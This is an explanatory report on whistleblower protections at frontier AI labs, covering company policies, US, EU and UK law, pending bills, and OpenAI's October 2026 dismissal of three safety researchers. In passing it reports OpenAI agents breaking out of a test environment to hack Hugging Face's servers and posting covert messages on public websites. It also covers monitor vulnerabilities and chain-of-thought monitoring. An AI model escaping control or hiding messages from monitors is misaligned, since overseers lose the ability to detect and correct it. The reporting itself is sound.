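The exception is in Europe. An appendix for EU staff says the law may protect public disclosure if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, if the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. These conditions are close to the fourth principle, and they define what counts as failure better than the signatories did. However, they apply to possible breaches of EU law, not to every serious risk. An OpenAI engineer in Dublin might therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence lacks.

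It is unclear whether Google DeepMind and Anthropic have fully granted the fourth principle. The November 2025 survey asked whether a company's policy explicitly protects staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. Both companies chose "Full – broadly protected", and the index later gave Google 10 out of 10 on this point. But OpenAI chose the same answer even though it lists media leaks as misconduct, and it noted that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The answer is therefore weak evidence of how Google DeepMind or Anthropic would treat an employee who called a reporter. The full policies would settle the question, but Google has not published its policy and Anthropic has published only part of its own.

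Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to restrict staff from raising safety concerns publicly, which comes fairly close to the open criticism described in the letter's third principle. The promise does not permit staff to reveal confidential information, and the index gives Anthropic zero for protecting last-resort disclosures to the media, despite the company's survey answer. Meta also gets zero. xAI said it protects outside disclosures only when they are made to a competent authority.

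The table shows the labs' positions alongside the index's scores. The policy score averages five groups of criteria, and the governance grade also reflects a company's legal structure and how it has treated people who spoke up.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public whistleblowing policy | Yes, for its safety framework | Yes | No, only a code of conduct | No, only a summary | No |
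| 1. No non-disparagement terms or equity threats over risk concerns | Largely granted | Largely granted | Exceptions for safety reports, by its own account | Not granted | No known commitment |
| 2. Anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts | Partly: the board gets regular updates | Partly: the board may hear | Partly: details not public | Partly: AI procedure in development | Weak: no board access listed |
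| 3. Open criticism that protects trade secrets | Largely granted | Partly | Unclear | No known commitment | Authorities only |
| 4. No retaliation for public disclosure as a last resort | Yes, by its own account | Limited cases under EU law | Yes, by its own account | No known commitment | No |
| Policy score, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Governance grade | B | C | C- | D+ | F |

### How far to trust the ratings

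Small differences between the policy scores mean very little. For example, the index gives OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous contact, although the company's published policy describes such contact. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6 and remove most of Anthropic's lead. A zero can mean that a company lacks a safeguard or that nobody could find out whether it has one. For xAI, which has published no policy and skipped the latest survey, it is often impossible to tell which.

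The outside judges are also not fully independent of the cause. AIWI supported the Future of Life Institute's research on policy quality and used the institute's data in its own assessment of OpenAI. Stuart Russell, who endorsed the letter, is one of the seven experts on the index's panel. The grades may still be right, but agreement between the two organisations is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no ties.

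The governance grades differ much more than the policy scores, partly because the panel also considered how companies behave. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. At OpenAI, they pointed to the January 2026 firing of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination as its reason. At Google, they noted retaliation complaints, including one from a DeepMind engineer who says he lost his job for protesting against military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. Contested cases like these are an unreliable basis for a grade, since an allegation can be false and a company with no known cases may have frightened its employees into silence.

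AIWI has tracked OpenAI's policy most closely. It judged that the 2026 revision addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations at least partly, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI also warns that an internal policy does not usually give employees rights they can enforce in court, and that at-will contracts tend to leave the company free to dismiss them. It therefore advises anyone with a high-stakes concern to see an independent lawyer before using even a well-designed hotline.

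The best test of the hotlines would be their results, but all five labs score zero in the index for publishing measures such as how many reports they receive, how long inquiries take and how many people later complain of retaliation. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so it is reasonable to ask the same of other large companies. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab acts on the warnings it receives or ignores them.

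## Which disclosures does the law protect?

Company whistleblowing policies rarely give employees a right they can enforce in court. Statutes do, but most American ones protect employees only if they report that someone broke the law, and many of the dangers that worry lab staff don't involve lawbreaking.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use a recent incident to illustrate a gap in whistleblower protection. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government agency.

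The Whistleblower Protection Act has for decades protected federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if no one broke a rule. Employees of private companies have no equivalent protection, only separate statutes that each cover a particular industry or type of wrongdoing.

One argument for protecting only reports of illegality is that courts can check them against a statute, while competent engineers often disagree about whether a launch is too dangerous. Employers might also fear that everyone who lost such a disagreement would sue. The standard for government employees partly addresses both concerns by requiring that the danger be specific and the employee's belief reasonable. An illegality test also works only if legislators foresaw the danger, which is a lot to expect in AI.

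### Fraud against investors

The strongest federal protections cover disclosures about financial wrongdoing. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. That includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so. The rule also applies to private companies, and the SEC need not show that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

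In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. According to their letter, which The Washington Post reported, the agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already dropped non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

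If the letter described the agreements correctly, the complaint was fairly strong, since the SEC had punished Monolith for the award waiver alone. But the SEC appears to have announced no penalty against OpenAI, and it rarely explains why a complaint led to nothing. A fine would probably have done OpenAI little harm, since one of the largest under the rule, against J.P. Morgan in January 2024, was $18 million.

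The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules. It covers reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who faces retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department takes longer than 180 days to decide. The company cannot enforce an earlier agreement to settle such disputes in private arbitration.

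Anthropic's staff gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. Until then, an employee who told only her manager that Anthropic was misleading investors would have had little federal protection. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its ban on retaliation protects only people who have already reported to the SEC. Google's and Meta's employees have had Sarbanes-Oxley protection for years, and OpenAI's will get it if the company lists.

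Listing on a stock exchange may also make more of a lab's safety failures reportable, because listed companies have to tell investors a great deal about their risks. Suppose the engineer's lab is listed and has told shareholders that it tests every model for hacking ability before launch. The empty entry in the launch records is then evidence that the lab may have misled them, and she could report possible securities fraud if the missing test would matter to an investor. If the lab had told shareholders that it sometimes skips tests, she would have no fraud to report, even though the launch would be just as dangerous.

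### Secrets and severance terms

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an employee immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore show a lawyer the launch records even if they described a secret training method. She would not have this immunity if she gave the records to a reporter, or if she showed an official a trade secret to explain a danger that was legal.

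The same act does not excuse unlawful access to the material. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee for taking secrets, but it cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from her under the act.

The National Labor Relations Board's 2023 ruling in McLaren Macomb gives departing staff a little help, since a company can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement whose terms are too broad. But the ruling protects only talk about working conditions, and it may not last, because the board took the opposite view in 2020 and its positions tend to change with its membership.

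Since 2022, California has barred separation agreements that stop someone from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. Employers must also allow at least five business days to consult a lawyer, so the seven-day deadline OpenAI set for some departing employees was close to the legal minimum.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, narrows the gap partly by making more conduct illegal. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A company that skips a test its framework requires breaks state law.

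California's general whistleblower law can then protect any employee who reports the breach. It covers reports of suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that staff can also report misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to report serious incidents to the state. So the engineer can tell California's Attorney General about the missing test, whatever her job at the lab.

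SB 53 also protects some reports of dangers that break no law, but only if a "covered employee" makes them. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars retaliation against a covered employee for reporting a danger if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not make a contract or policy that prevents such a report.

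A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI finds this definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, since some thefts of model weights count as critical safety incidents, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. An employee may not know which reading is right until a court decides her case.

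The danger must also be very large. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition, however much damage it does.

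These limits can produce odd results. Suppose a covered employee is almost certain that a model will seriously injure 40 people. SB 53 does not protect her for reporting this unless the company is breaking a law. If she instead reports a 1% chance that the model will help someone kill 10,000 people with a virus, the law may protect her, depending on whether a court considers 1% a "material" risk. The expected number of deaths in the second case is 100, so there is good reason to protect that warning, but it is hard to see why she should lose her job for the first.

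SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any who are accused in the report. Some of what labs present as good policy is therefore a legal duty for companies the law covers. Employees can use the process if they report in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee could use the channel properly, have her anonymity breached, and then find that her evidence was too weak for the law to protect her.

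An employee who wins in court can recover her legal fees. She can also ask for an early order to stop the retaliation, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant it. The order stays in force while the company appeals. This may matter more than the fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation. That is a small sum for a large developer, since a company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as one.

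SB 53 does not protect contractors or the staff of third-party evaluators. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Their omission is serious because labs often hire contractors to attack and evaluate their models.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which companies the law covers. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have exceeded that threshold, and only OpenAI as a large developer. Labs seldom publish how much computing they use for training, so others may have exceeded it too.

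The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a disappointed advocate who said legislators had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people and certain threats. Some other safety groups, including a few that AI firms fund, thought states should be careful because too much mandatory transparency could put developers at a competitive disadvantage. That worry is reasonable for published information but weak for confidential reports to the Attorney General, because competitors do not see them.

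Even if the law fully protects an employee who warns of a risk, nobody may have the power to act on the warning. If the company has broken no law, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* (2026). Like SB 53, it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report incidents.

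The RAISE Act appears to leave retaliation to New York's general whistleblower law, which covers more than California's. Since 2022 that law has protected employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. The law has no 50-person threshold, and the Institute for Law & AI says the law covers significant harm to even one person. A researcher in a lab's New York office may therefore have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacks, although most frontier lab staff live in California.

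The governor of Illinois signed a third state law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the whistleblower duties begin in January 2027 and the framework and audit duties a year later. During 2027, an employee who reports a lab for ignoring its own framework may therefore be reporting something that does not yet violate the Illinois act.

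### The EU and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, also protects reports of breaches, but its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without violating it. It covers contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, and extends to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. Whistleblowers can go to an authority without reporting to the company first. They need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true.

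The directive treats secrecy and access rules differently from US law. A whistleblower is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Nor is she liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer in Dublin who opened a restricted folder to check for the missing result would therefore have a much better defence than one in San Francisco.

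Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the EU Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so a decision that is dangerous but lawful in the United States may well be a breach in Europe. An employee still has to judge whether a safeguard is weak enough to break the law, which can be almost as hard as judging whether it is dangerous.

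In November 2025 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, opened an online tool for reporting breaches. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. The tool opened about eight months before the AI Act's whistleblower protection began, so the earliest users had to rely on other EU law, such as product safety rules. An employee in California can use the tool too, but would struggle to make a Californian employer obey European rules on retaliation.

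The directive protects disclosure to the press in limited cases. One is when the whistleblower has already told an authority, and the authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in complicated cases. The others include an imminent danger to the public, and OpenAI's policy repeats them for its European staff.

Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is outside the EU and has protected workers who report danger since the 1990s. A worker there can report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law. The law may also protect her for telling a journalist, if that was reasonable in the circumstances and she meets other conditions, such as having already told her employer. No contract can take these rights away. Private companies in Britain have been able to operate under this law for decades.

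### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress is considering a similar standard for AI workers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the Senate with co-sponsors from both parties, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to act.

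The bill would also protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. That definition fits the memo Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote at OpenAI about the theft of model weights. The bill might not cover his decision to show the memo to the board, since it protects internal reports to people "working for the employer", and a company could argue that an outside director doesn't work for it.

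An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could seek a jury trial in federal court. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No employment contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The bill's supporters include 22 groups that wrote to the responsible committee's chairman, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Some of them still want changes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that the company could defend itself by pointing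 to any response, however cosmetic. The phrase is a weakness, but perhaps a smaller one than they suggest. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" meets the definition, so she would have to show only that she had good reason to think the response was inadequate.

Their point about equity may matter more in practice. The bill doubles lost pay but doesn't mention shares, and courts disagree about how to treat unvested equity. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, might spend a year out of work after an unlawful dismissal. If the court counts only her cash pay, the doubled award is $557,000, the same as her normal income for the year. If it counts the equity too, she gets about $1.1 million. The court's decision on this matters more to lab staff than to most workers because so much of their pay is in shares.

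Gitau and colleagues would also protect outside evaluators, reports of state-law violations, whistleblowers' visa status, and public disclosure after other channels fail. They want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. The bill voids waivers of the rights it grants, but their proposal would add a rule like 21F-17 that forbids companies to discourage reports at all. A clause can still frighten employees who do not know it is unenforceable, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed.

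The bill went to a Senate committee on May 15, 2025, the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In early December 2026, Congress was still working on the defence bill, and the whistleblower protections were not law.

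### The rival bills and state law

The main alternative is a discussion draft published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) copies much of Grassley's bill, including double back pay and protection for contractors, but it defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft's lack of effective whistleblower protection a "serious defect", because state laws already protect people who report illegal acts.

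The draft might help whistleblowers more than its critics assume, because it also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the federal employees' whistleblower law, the source of the "substantial and specific danger" standard. A lawyer could argue that this extends the standard to private AI companies. A company would reply that those paragraphs concern government workers, and it could cite the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. The company's reading seems more likely to win, but a short amendment could settle the question. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix the section.

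For three years, the draft would also override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The sponsors say these include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They also say whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

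The draft would require large developers to comply with their safety frameworks, so the engineer could still report the skipped test, now as a breach of federal law. Contractors would gain protection that they lack under California law. But if courts decided that SB 53's whistleblower section regulates AI development, covered employees in California could lose the right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. New York's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because the draft exempts laws of general applicability.

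No federal statute has overridden the state laws so far. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them by executive order.

A narrower bill, which appeared on October 9, 2026, would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). It might protect an employee who reveals that a lab lied to customers about its safety tests, but probably not one who reveals that a lab launched a model despite poor results it had truthfully reported to them.

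### Four disclosures compared

The table applies these laws to four disclosures by a lab employee. In the first, she tells the SEC that the company deceived investors. In the second, she tells a state attorney general that the company broke its published safety framework. In the third, she tells a regulator about the company's lawful release of a model that she reasonably thinks is dangerous. In the fourth, she tells a journalist about the same release. The last two rows show what the federal proposals would do if Congress passed them as written.

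| | Investor fraud, to the SEC | Broken safety commitment, to a state attorney general | Lawful but dangerous release, to a regulator | The same release, to a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law now | Yes | No | No | No |
| California | Yes | Yes, at a large developer | Only covered employees, and only for catastrophic risks | No |
| New York | Yes | Yes from 2027; until then, only if it creates a serious danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
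| EU | Only if she reports a breach of EU law to a European authority | Only if she reports a breach of EU law to a European authority | No, unless it defeats the purpose of an EU rule | No, unless it defeats the purpose of an EU rule, and then only as a last resort |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, if connected with AI | Only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a serious danger unaddressed | Yes, if the company's response seems inadequate | No |
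| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, if connected with AI | Probably | Probably not | No |

Employees who want to report a danger that breaks no law would gain the most from Grassley's bill. Neither proposal would help those who want to talk to a journalist, although Congress could copy the European conditions for public disclosure.

"Yes" in the table means only that the law forbids retaliation for the disclosure. The employee still has to show that the employer retaliated.

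### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit that they fired someone for a report, so Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53 and both federal proposals divide the burden of proof. The employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, meaning that it played some part, even if other reasons mattered more. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, where a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

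Suppose the engineer reports the missing test, and two weeks later the lab fires her for opening a restricted folder. A manager complained about the report in an email, so she can show that it contributed to her firing. The lab replies that it would have fired anyone who opened the folder. According to its records, ten other employees broke the same rule and it fired six of them. That suggests roughly a 60% chance that it would have fired her anyway, which might satisfy the usual standard but probably not the higher one. If it had fired all ten, it would have a good chance of winning, even if her manager welcomed the excuse to fire her. The test favours companies that enforce their access rules consistently, and it gives employees a good reason to follow those rules.

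The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a Sarbanes-Oxley case decided in February 2024, that an employee does not have to prove the employer acted with "retaliatory intent". A company that fires someone because of a protected report has broken the law, even if it bears the employee no ill will. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew his reports in their favour, and UBS fired him in 2012, soon after a strong performance review. The bank said it was cutting staff. A jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that he did not.

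The ruling matters for AI labs because a manager may sincerely think that an employee who reports problems is difficult to work with or no longer a good fit. Under *Murray*, that belief is no defence if the report caused it. But the case also shows how slow and uncertain these claims are. Murray won in the Supreme Court, but in February 2025, thirteen years after his dismissal, the appeals court set the verdict aside again, this time because the judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely, and ordered a new trial.

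Aschenbrenner probably had no whistleblower claim when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, because poor security is not in itself illegal. If a law had protected his security memo, and he could prove that the warning he had received over it turned a lesser penalty into dismissal, he would have come close to establishing that the memo was a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have had to show convincingly that it would have fired him solely for the document he shared with outsiders.

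## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in October 2026?

OpenAI says it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because they mishandled sensitive information. The three call this a pretext. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. The researchers published an open letter a week later, and the company replied the next day. By late October, OpenAI still had not said publicly what any of the three had done.

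### The summer before the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the hack. METR released a detailed report in late August, as Chan notes, though the investigators called their inquiry "brief".

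The two organisations also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI from July 21 to August 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). METR reported vulnerabilities in the older version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had patched the ones affecting the live system, but METR said it had not evaluated that claim. Details of such flaws could help an attacker, so OpenAI had a legitimate interest in how its staff communicated with evaluators, even those it had invited.

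The inquiry also drew questions from Senator Richard Blumenthal, which his office published on September 9 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). In them, he accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. He also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. He wanted answers by September 24.

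On September 12 Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving third-party evaluators more access. The dismissed researchers describe this as a public commitment to "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI dismissed them less than three weeks later, and they feared the company would use their case as an excuse to back out of that commitment.

### Korbak and METR

Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he co-wrote the company's safety strategy. During the Hugging Face investigation, he was the technical point of contact for METR, so he had to discuss a sensitive incident with outsiders.

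Korbak says he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had lost his job "because of the way I communicated with METR", but did not specify what he had said or when. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job." He says the company gave no other reason and put nothing in writing.

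That shows he was allowed to talk to METR, but not that he was allowed to share everything he told it. He might have passed on a document that OpenAI meant to withhold, or sent an approved document through an unapproved app. Either could break a rule, but sharing a withheld document would be much more serious. "The way I communicated" fits using an unapproved app a little better, although it is only Korbak's report of what he heard.

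The technical contact's job could have led to trouble. If METR asked why nobody had noticed the agents' messages for weeks, the contact could answer from memory in two minutes, or send the question to the company's lawyers and reply in a week. An evaluator trying to understand an unfamiliar incident quickly would much prefer the immediate answer, while a company that expects questions from senators and perhaps a lawsuit would prefer the legal review. In their open letter of October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that close communication was essential to building trust and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they then stood.

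OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Forlini. NPR paraphrased the company as telling it that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. This most naturally means that some of the alleged violations did involve that work. If so, Korbak may have accurately reported what he heard in the meeting, and OpenAI may dispute only that this work was the whole reason for the dismissals.

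METR probably knows much of what Korbak told it, but declined to comment on the dismissals. Its silence is weak evidence for either side, because an evaluator depends on the lab's cooperation and may have promised to keep its dealings confidential.

### Balesni and the talks between companies

Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, a lab that studies misaligned AI. At OpenAI he took part in the Hugging Face investigation and worked on keeping models monitorable. The monitorability work led to much of his contact with outsiders.

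Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read these steps for warning signs, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only while the steps remain readable and reflect what the model is doing. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, a monitor would have less evidence to check. The three researchers began a position paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, and two of them were its lead authors. The paper, published in July 2025, argued that monitoring the chain of thought can help detect risks but is imperfect and may be fragile.

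A lab that gave up a more capable design to keep its models readable could fall behind rivals that did not. Balesni was therefore working on joint commitments by several companies, which he could hardly do without talking to people outside OpenAI.

He says that in his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and says he never shared any. In their letter, the three researchers add that he coordinated with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported the project. They say he checked in with his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

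The claim about senior support deserves some weight. The three addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board, and to two other oversight bodies. Some recipients could probably have found out quickly if Balesni had invented the board's involvement.

But a director who supported the talks might not have approved every document. Balesni also seems to have decided for himself what was sensitive, as Leopold Aschenbrenner says he did with the document that led to his firing in 2024. That judgment is especially hard when the subject is model design. If a lab proposes that everyone give up a technique, its rivals may guess that the lab has tried it and found that it works. So Balesni could have told a competitor something useful even if he had removed every number and line of code.

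The reason he says he was given, "speaking too much," sounds more like a complaint about his judgment or loyalty than a finding that he broke a rule. An investigator who had found a forbidden disclosure could have named it. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or corrected his account of the call.

### Wang and the executive's email

Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing", which staff later used in a petition.

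She says OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she told them she no longer needed it. She says she could not remove it or log out herself, and that the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to show who they were for. According to the letter, she clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and again asked IT to end her access.

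Much of this should be easy to check. If Wang is right, OpenAI has records of the original permission, a request to remove it made before the incident, and a message to the executive sent soon after she opened the email. Her prompt report is fairly good evidence that she opened the email by accident, since someone snooping would usually keep quiet unless she feared the executive would notice.

OpenAI's published policy counts improper system access as misconduct, but one accidental click, using access the company had failed to remove, would be a minor case. OpenAI told NPR that the three employees violated its policies more than once. Its public statements treat the three as a group, so it is unclear whether Wang herself is accused of multiple violations or the company is adding up the conduct of all three. If she is, the company must be accusing her of something besides the click. Otherwise,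 the click may be its only accusation against her.

Wang's case also complicates the researchers' explanation. If OpenAI only wanted to punish contact with METR, that would not explain her dismissal, because neither the reason she was given nor her reply involves an evaluator. In a post on X, she alleged more broadly that anyone at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

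The researchers also heard that people at OpenAI were repeating an allegation about a "shared board-level memo". They say OpenAI never raised it with them and that it rests on a mistaken assumption. They do not say in their letter which of them the allegation concerned, or whether it was related to the email Wang opened. If the company relied on this allegation, it dismissed at least one of them without hearing a response to it.

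### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI confirmed the three researchers' departures on October 1. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that they had violated company protocols. In a statement that Forlini quotes, the company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken "the trust essential to our work".

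OpenAI said more after the letter appeared. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its October 9 statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a significant breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations.

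This position is coherent. A lab that is about to give outsiders more access needs staff who will respect the limits of that access, and it might reasonably treat several small breaches more seriously than one. An employer can also value someone's safety research and still dismiss them for mishandling secrets.

OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo by a research leader, whom NPR does not name. The company said it had shared the memo with staff on October 7, the day before the researchers went public. The leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

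The memo shows that OpenAI wanted its staff to hear this even before the dispute became fully public, but it is weak evidence about why the company dismissed the three. It describes a general practice, which could have exceptions, and does not fully address the claim by two of them, Korbak and Balesni, that they lost their jobs over contact with outside organisations. As with OpenAI's denial in Aschenbrenner's case, both sides could be describing the same decision in different words.

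### The article in The Information

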